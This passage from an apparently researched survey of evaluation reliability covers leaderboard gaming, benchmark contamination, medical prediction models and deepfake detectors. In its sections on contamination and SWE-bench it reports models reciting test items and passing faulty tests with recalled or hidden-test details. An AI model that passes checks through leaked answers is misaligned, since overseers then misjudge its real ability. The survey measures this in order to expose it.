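Showing only overall records was safer but still produced many false winners, because even a tiny improvement counted as a record. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56% to 8% with overall records and from 93% to 67% with task scores. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and nobody knows how often ordinary development has a similar effect.

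### Publishing only the best score

Companies can inflate their scores without any such attack if they test many models and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. It let some companies test several versions privately and choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

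The researchers entered the same model twice under different names to see how much luck mattered. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If a company entered 27 identical copies, the best would on average score about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the best one's lead would be genuine. This inflation can occur even though visitors to Chatbot Arena write new questions every day, because a company can still pick the version that happened to get favourable votes.

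Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's final training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. Testing the model on new questions from the same website would not reveal this advantage, because the model has learned what the site's visitors tend to ask and prefer.

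Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They recommend that the site publish every version's score and limit each company to testing about three versions at a time. The best score would still partly reflect luck, but readers could see how many versions the company had tried.

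## New text and new questions for language models

Researchers have also built new test sets for language tasks. Older language models were trained for each task on one fixed set of labelled examples, so any example outside that set was new to them. Current models are trained on much of the public web, which may include the test questions and their answers.

### Reading comprehension on four kinds of text

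In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a model is given a Wikipedia paragraph and a question whose answer is a phrase in that paragraph. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer and the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave. If the reference answer is "baseball" and the model answers "full baseball team", these shares are 1/3 and 1, so F1 is 50%.

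For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, John Miller and three colleagues collected four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. They had SQuAD's original code, and they gave workers the same instructions, screens and hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. The first set used mid-2016 versions of 48 previously unused articles from SQuAD's list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The other three used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

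SQuAD's leaderboard had required entrants to upload their models, so Miller's team could run more than 100 of them with their original settings. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

| New test set | Average change for models (F1 points) | Change for people (F1 points) | Slope of new score against old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −1.5 | −2.7 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | −3.8 | −0.1 | 1.02 |
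| Reddit | −14.0 | −2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | −17.4 | −3.0 | 1.36 |

The Wikipedia set separates the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which the rebuilt image test sets could not do. Its text comes from the original source, so the distribution gap should be close to zero. Adaptivity can explain at most about 1.5 points of the drop on average, unless the new questions are easier. The other three sets differ from the Wikipedia set only in their text. Subtracting 1.5 points from their drops leaves about 2 points due to the change in text for newspaper articles, 12.5 for Reddit and 16 for Amazon.

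The questions in the new Wikipedia set are probably a little harder than those in the SQuAD test set, or their reference answers a little less consistent. People scored 2.7 points lower on the new set, and overfitting to the SQuAD test set can't explain their drop. XLNet, the best model, also lost 2.7 points, while a much weaker model lost 0.7. The slope of 0.92 means that better models lost more, which could be a sign of slight overfitting.

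People lost only about three points on Reddit and Amazon, so unclear questions can't explain most of the models' drop there. Miller's team found that differences in answer types, sentence structure and the kinds of reasoning required also explained little of it. Delphi, a model trained on several question-answering datasets, beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, but many other models with extra training data did no better than before.

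### Old name taggers on recent news

Text from the same source can change over time because the world it describes changes. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, studied models that mark the names of people, organisations and places in news articles. The standard dataset for this task, CoNLL-2003, takes almost all its test articles from three days of Reuters news in December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days of December 2020 and labelled about the same amount of text. They mixed in old articles to check that their labels followed the original style.

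They trained more than 20 models on the original data and tested them on both sets. One neural network from 2016 lost 20% of its F1 score on the new articles, and a tagger from 2005 lost 13%. RoBERTa, which was first trained on a large amount of web text, gained 0.6%. Across all the models, a one-point lead on the 1996 articles corresponded to a lead of about 2.7 points on the 2020 ones.

To look for overfitting, Liu and Ritter shuffled the original dataset into new training and test parts and trained the models again. Nearly all scored higher on the new test part than on the old one, which suggests that reusing the old test set had not inflated scores. They tried only one shuffle, though, and it may have produced an easy test part. Shuffling also puts articles from the same days into both parts, so the names in the test articles are more likely to have appeared in training.

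The age of the training text explains more of the drop. ELMo is a component that learns how words are used from raw text, before the tagger is trained on labelled names. The original version was trained on news from no later than 2011. When Liu and Ritter retrained it on news from 2016 to 2019, the tagger's F1 score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 articles hardly changed.

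### When the test is in the training data

Liu and Ritter could rule out that their models had seen the new articles, because all the training text was older. This is hard to rule out for a test that has been online for years. An early sign of the problem came from SQuAD, which has secret test answers but also a public development set with answers. All but three models scored about the same on both sets, and those three had trained on the development set.

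The developers of those models trained on the questions directly, but developers can also do this by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways it happens. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, or they collect blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers fine-tune models on question-and-answer collections that resemble the benchmark, or they add the test questions on purpose to raise a score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that filtering is difficult because people quickly copy new benchmarks into other code repositories, forums and datasets.

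Contamination is therefore a fourth possible reason for a lower score on new questions, besides the adaptivity, distribution and sampling gaps. In the equation from the first section, it belongs in the same bracket as adaptivity, because memorised answers raise accuracy on the old test set above population accuracy. Adaptivity builds up as researchers look at scores, so limiting submissions reduces it, but a contaminated model can have an inflated score the first time anyone tests it.

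The size of the inflation depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model can work out a share p of the questions, and has memorised the answers to a share m of them regardless of difficulty. It scores m + (1 − m)p on the old questions and p on equally hard new ones, so the drop is

m(1 − p)

A strong model can have seen much of a test and still score almost as well on new questions. If a model has memorised 30% of the answers and can solve 80% of the questions without having memorised them, its score falls by 6 points on new questions. If it can solve 98%, its score falls by only 0.6 points.

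### GSM1k

GSM8k is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match it. They kept the problems private and used no language model to write them.

The writers saw three GSM8k problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every review. The team then removed 170 more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers.

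Zhang and colleagues checked the match between the new problems and GSM8k in three ways. People who saw four GSM8k problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained on data from before GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. These checks would probably have caught a large difference in difficulty but not a small one. Only fourteen people took the timed test, and the two models are so weak at arithmetic that a difference would hardly show. The number of steps is also a rough measure of difficulty, so matching on it could have introduced a bias like the one in ImageNetV2.

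The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. The strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. Even models with a large drop could do arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

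The strong models' developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It is the biggest in the family, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. The formula above predicts the same pattern if every Mistral model had memorised the same share of the answers.

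To test whether memorisation caused the drops, the researchers measured how readily each model would generate the GSM8k test questions. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text given what came before. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over a question, and dividing by its number of characters, gives a score that is higher for text the model finds more predictable. Models with higher scores tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would make the link stronger.)

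Some models don't fit this explanation. Math-Shepherd, based on a Mistral model, had one of the largest drops but did not predict the text of the test questions especially well. The Llemma models predicted it very well and had almost no drop, and their public training data contains a few GSM8k problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on problems similar to GSM8k, or chose among versions of a model by its GSM8k score. The second practice is ordinary adaptivity, so a drop on GSM1k can't be attributed entirely to memorised questions.

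### Models that recite the test

A question may be predictable just because it is written in a common style. If a model writes out test questions that were not in its prompt, that is stronger evidence that they leaked into its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a search for such evidence in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

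ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, often continued through a test in the original order. In HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it reproduced a misspelling of "example". It wrote out 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8k, compared with 9% and 1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is much too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. Accuracy on the questions that had not leaked is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published figures.

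| Benchmark | Questions ERNIE reproduced | Original score | Score with those marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% (6 questions) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

On GSM8k, ERNIE solved 92% of the problems it could recite and 86% of those it could not. This suggests that memorisation added several points to its score, not the 74 that the adjustment removes. But this comparison is also imperfect, because ERNIE may have memorised some of the problems that it could not recite word for word, and longer problems are harder both to solve and to recite. Measuring the model's ability requires questions that it has never seen.

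### Competition problems newer than the model

Mathematics competitions supply new questions every year. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) sets 30 problems a year for strong high-school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model whose training data ends before the competition can't have memorised that year's problems, but they may be harder than the previous year's.

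*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used human contestants' scores to control for difficulty. Suppose the contestants who beat 90% of the field solved 60% of the problems in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A model that solves 50% in 2025 should have solved about 60% in 2024. If it solved 75%, the extra 15 points need another explanation, such as memorised answers.

Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than the human results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. On HMMT, a less famous competition, the differences were much smaller. This is good evidence of contamination, though the comparison assumes that the same problems are hard for people and for models. All the models were also tested on the same two 30-problem exams, so if the 2024 exam suited language models, it would have raised all their scores.

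A new exam can also contain old problems. Balunovic and colleagues found that similar versions of eight AIME 2025 problems were already online, although most of the eight were easy and made little difference to the results. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes more generally that recent publication alone doesn't make a test set clean.

A comparison without a human baseline is much harder to interpret. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model with training data up to July 2024 solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The researchers attributed the drop to harder problems. The model finished its reasoning on fewer of the new problems, and it solved every problem on which it did finish. But a partly memorised solution could also help a model finish, so the result is compatible with memorisation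 too.

The amount of reasoning a model uses can suggest whether it is recalling an answer. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet model that answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly using about 10 tokens each, too few for any hidden working. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 exam, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. Two problems are not much evidence, but an immediate correct answer to a competition problem looks more like recall than calculation.

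### Comparing scores before and after a cutoff

LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming. According to *SOD* (2026), it collects problems from three competition websites and records when each appeared, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. Its sixth release has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. All of them are older than the models of late 2026, and *BenchEvolver* (2026) already treats many of the medium and hard ones as too easy to distinguish the best models.

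Earlier tests on LiveCodeBench had found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on problems published after their cutoffs. *Test of Time* (2025) used another model, o4-mini, to reword 400 of the problems without changing the solutions, and the decline disappeared. If the later problems had been harder, the decline should have remained, unless the rewording offset the extra difficulty. The result is consistent with the models having recognised the wording of the older problems. A test made of reworded questions may therefore show no decline even if a model has seen the originals.

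A decline can also appear without memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were settled only after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Models know more about the world near their cutoff than a year later, so their forecasts get worse as time passes.

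Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone can't separate memorisation from this genuine loss of knowledge, however many questions the tester uses. They recommend also using either the cutoff date or a second model that has memorised neither the old nor the new answers. If the cutoff date is known, a tester can look for a sudden fall in accuracy at that point, since genuine knowledge should fade gradually.

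Suppose the model under test falls from 70% on old questions to 55% on new ones, while the clean model falls from 50% to 40%. The clean model's 10-point drop estimates the effect of harder questions and older knowledge. The tested model drops 5 points more, which is the estimated effect of memorisation. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both models would have lost the same number of points without memorisation. That assumption is doubtful when their accuracies are far apart, as in the earlier model of image difficulty.

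Zhang and Stadie deliberately trained a model on some outcomes. Their methods detected this and did not flag an otherwise identical model that hadn't been trained on those outcomes. They then found a sudden change at a cutoff in one leading model. Five others had looked suspicious in a plain before-and-after comparison, but Zhang and Stadie found no significant sign of memorisation in them at the dates they tested.

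### Software-engineering tasks

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real bugs in public Python projects, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI published this selection in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

OpenAI used one model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with varied prompts and hints. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks. Gemini could reproduce a task's description and the changed lines of code from the task's identification number alone.

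Faulty tests make memorisation more valuable. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious faults in 59% of them. Some tests pass only if the code uses a particular function name that the task description never mentions, so a model that remembers the original code can pass where a correct fix with a different name fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and its reasoning for one of them included the software version that had introduced a required but unstated setting. A network that has learned ImageNet's labelling mistakes gains an advantage in much the same way.

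Newer tasks avoid the memorised fixes, but they may again differ in difficulty from the older ones. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 46.8% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 bugs that postdate its release, taken from SWE-rebench, a collection that regularly adds new tasks. These two figures alone are not enough to tell how much of the 29.5-point difference is due to harder bugs.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, therefore kept the old bugs and disguised the code around them. They renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code, rewrote parts of it and reworded the bug reports, and they checked that the software still behaved the same way. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested. The largest drop was for a model tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.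 Renaming caused most of the drop, and rewording the bug reports had little or no effect. In one case, an agent took 37 actions to fix a bug in the original code and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised version.

The disguise might make any bug harder to fix, so Chen and colleagues also applied it to the 110 new bugs. GPT-5.4-mini fixed 17.3% of them, the same share as before. This control is sensible but weak. The model's score on the old bugs had fallen by about a quarter, from 46.8% to 35.6%. The same proportional fall on the new bugs would mean only four or five fewer fixes, a difference that chance could easily hide.

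The drop of 6 to 14 points reflects general familiarity with popular software as well as memory of the test. The old bugs come from famous projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites, and an experienced Django programmer who had never seen the answers would also work more slowly if somebody renamed everything in it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a similar experiment on newer models, with changes to the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 programming tasks in their original form and 68.0% after changes to the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The experiment had no control, so harder tasks could explain some of these drops. On a different benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that apparently came from the hidden tests and weren't in its instructions while working on 9 of 63 tasks. Its predecessor did so on one.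 An automatic grader made these judgements, and a model may sometimes guess a conventional requirement correctly, but guessing alone can't easily explain the increase.

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer signs of contamination. It has since withdrawn that advice. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

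### New questions every month

Mathematics competitions no longer challenge the best models, so the MathArena team has retired them from its main ranking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that draws questions from newly published research papers. A language model extracts possible questions, a person reviews them, and models then try to answer them without internet access. Each monthly edition costs about $100 in computing and takes a day of human work. The team retires it after three months, before many models can train on it.

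Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, and take this as a sign that contamination is low. Zhang and Stadie's proof applies here too, since easier new questions could hide the effect of memorised answers to old ones. Dekoninck's team also made the questions harder in August 2026 because models had improved so quickly. With AIME, human contestants' results could show how much the difficulty had changed, but there are no such results for these monthly research mathematics questions.

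## Published classifiers tested on new patients and new media

A hospital considering a model that warns of dangerous infections wants to know how well it works on the hospital's own patients, who may be older or sicker than the patients the developer studied. The hospital's doctors may also order different tests. In an external validation, researchers test a finished model on patients from a different place or time.

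Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, contrast external validation with internal validation, which uses patients from the population that supplied the training data. Internal validation can reveal overfitting, while external validation tests whether performance carries over to another setting. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, they tried to match the original data distribution as closely as possible. Researchers doing an external validation accept differences between the new and original data because the model's users will face them too.

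The word "validation" causes confusion, as Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*. In machine learning it usually means tuning a model during development, but in medicine it means testing the finished model.

### What AUC measures

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions. If 7% of patients develop an infection, a model that never raises an alarm is 93% accurate. Medical researchers therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition (a case) than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half:

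AUC = Pr( case scores higher ) + ½ × Pr( tie )

For example, suppose two cases score 9 and 4, and three non-cases score 6, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a case with a non-case, and the case scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It doesn't change if every risk estimate doubles, or if a hospital raises the score that triggers an alert. It also doesn't show what share of alerts will be correct, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. If a model flags 60% of patients with the condition and 10% of those without it, 60% of its alerts are correct when one patient in five has the condition, but only 11% when one in fifty does.

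### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose medical-records software serves more than half of US patients, released a sepsis model that regularly updates an estimate of each hospital patient's risk. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

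In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case.

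Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible even if that means more false alarms, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is a benefit, but there was only one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

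The drop in AUC doesn't show that Epic miscalculated its own figure. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients.

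University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients that measured how much the timing of the scores matters. The AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect an infection, so the model's scores may have reflected their suspicions. Over the whole stay, the model did at least as well at Michigan as Epic had reported. The fall to 0.63 therefore probably came more from a stricter test than from unusual patients or overfitting.

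The Epic sepsis model's performance also depends on the patients. Across more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In two Houston emergency departments, half the alerts for patients with sepsis came only after it had begun, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

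### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version ran in the background on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis, and scored 0.65 to 0.84. This is good evidence of a real improvement, but all four health systems had retrained the new version, so the study doesn't show how well it works without retraining.

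The new version still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold varied by hospital from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so copying another hospital's setting could produce far too many alerts or far too few. At Michigan, the study also had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

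Two other studies from 2026 show how much the result depends on the scoring method. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues) applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 encounters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues) tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays. It first gave each stay one score, as most studies do, and then judged the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

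| Study | Method of scoring | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Per stay, definition for tracking sepsis nationally | 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Per stay, definition common in research | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Per stay, definition based on Medicare's quality measure | 0.94 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Per stay | 0.86 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Hour by hour | 0.62 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Hour by hour, with further alerts muted for eight hours after each one | 0.53 |

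Scoring per stay favors the model because it ignores false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis, and because most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The hourly figure better reflects what a doctor who sees an alert wants to know, which is whether the patient will soon have sepsis. Scored hourly, the model raised 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when scored per stay.

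The choice of patients can raise the AUC in the same way. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the model's AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency patients who went home, and the model could easily rank most of them below the sepsis cases. Including these patients raises the AUC without making the model more useful on the wards.

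### From one clinical trial to another

The Epic studies compared a developer's figure with results from elsewhere. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues produced both sets of results themselves. They trained a model on each of five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia (1,513 patients in all) to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. The models used 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. All five trials measured symptoms on the same scale, and the researchers registered their design in advance.

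They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of remissions and the percentage of non-remissions that the model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests clearly better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 72% | 5 of 5 |
| Patients held back from the same trial | 60% | 3 of 5 |
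| Patients from a different trial | 54% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 2 of 5 |

The test on held-back patients separates two causes of the 18-point drop between the training patients and a different trial. Overfitting to the training patients accounted for 12 points and the change of trial for about six. The six may be slightly too high. The researchers had used the same held-back patients to choose the best of 400 settings, so the 60% result on those patients probably includes some luck.

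Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. The patients may have differed too much between trials, one of which enrolled teenagers and another older adults. The trials may not have recorded the information that matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Or the outcome may depend on details of how each trial was run. The data can't show which explanation is right, though the models did hardly any better even between the most similar trials.

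A later study, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, reports that models with 33 informative predictors did generalise after training on only 384 patients. Adding many uninformative predictors prevented this, even with 1,414 patients. Remission may therefore be more predictable than the 2024 results suggest.

### Why medical models do worse elsewhere

Radiology algorithms usually perform worse on outside data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside images. More than 80% did worse, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covered 535 papers, but only 77 allowed a comparison between internal and external results. Performance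 fell by 6% on average, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% fall. The true average may be worse because of publication bias.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a case that helps to explain these drops. A neural network trained to find hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images. The AUC dropped to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight, recent falls and other characteristics. It dropped to 0.52 when they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the doctor's request. The network had apparently learned which patients and machines tend to go with fractures, and little about the fractures themselves. This kind of learning raises the AUC on held-back images from the same hospitals, but would not help at a hospital with different scanners.

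A model can also score lower because the new patients resemble each other more. If everyone in a study is between 60 and 65, a model that relies on age can hardly tell them apart, even if it estimates the effect of age perfectly. In a study of 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 on the original patients and 0.64 on patients from clinical trials, who tend to be more alike. Adjusting for these differences raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the mix of patients. Overfitting, differences in measurement, or changes in medical care could have contributed to the remaining 0.08.

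Most external validations don't allow even this partial division, because separating the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap requires a fresh sample from the original population, which they lack. They do measure how well the model ranks a hospital's patients, which the hospital needs to know before using it.

### Detectors of AI-generated media

Deepfake detectors try to recognise video, audio and images made or altered with AI. The fakes they must recognise change quickly because new generators keep appearing. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested published detectors on material that people came across in 2024. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service for checking suspicious media, and the rest came from posts flagged by users of X. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

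Seven people labelled each item as real, fake or unknown, using fact-checkers' articles, searches for the original source and visible signs of manipulation. They discarded the unknown items. The researchers then ran three open-source detectors for each type of media, retrained them on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial detectors.

| Media | Average AUC on the detectors' original tests | Average AUC on the 2024 material | Accuracy of best retrained detector | Accuracy of best commercial detector |
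|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their published scores give about 41% for video. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a 50% fall from 1.0 leaves a detector unable to tell real from fake.

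These results come from a collection that contains more hard cases than social media as a whole, because people usually submitted items when they couldn't tell whether they were real. For some of the audio, the labellers marked a clip as fake only if at least two commercial detectors had flagged it, which favours commercial audio detectors. The researchers estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because the labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked twice. But the labellers could look up where an item came from, while the detectors were given only the file.

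The retraining results suggest that the change in material caused much of the fall. Before retraining, two video detectors were on average 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. Retraining on a collection that included such videos cut the difference to 5%. This shows that the detectors could learn the new material, but testing whether their original scores were sound would take a fresh sample of the older deepfakes.

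For images, retraining seemed to help much less, and Chandra and colleagues blamed the small number of training images. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised the accuracy of one of the same methods from 63% to 81% by choosing its training settings more carefully. That almost matches the best commercial detector's 82%, so most of the apparent commercial lead on images came from how Chandra and colleagues had retrained the open-source detectors.

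Other tests on real-world deepfakes have had similar results. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested detectors from universities and governments on political deepfakes from social media and concluded that neither group's detectors were good enough. The university detectors did better, which the paper links to more recent training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites further audits with similar findings, including one in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

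### Can a model ever be validated?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever permanently validated, because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. One successful external validation shows only that a model worked in one place and period. For example, a model that predicted deaths in hospital had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of COVID-19 patients from 16 countries, but the results varied so much that the researchers expected its AUC in a new group to fall between 0.63 and 0.87.

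A model can also go out of date without a steady decline in its AUC. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By then it was overestimating the risk almost threefold, though its AUC showed that it still ranked patients about as well as before. Van Calster and colleagues therefore want researchers to check calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks, as carefully as AUC.

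If doctors treat the patients a model flags and prevent some of the deaths it predicted, the model will appear to overestimate risk. Nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without the treatment.

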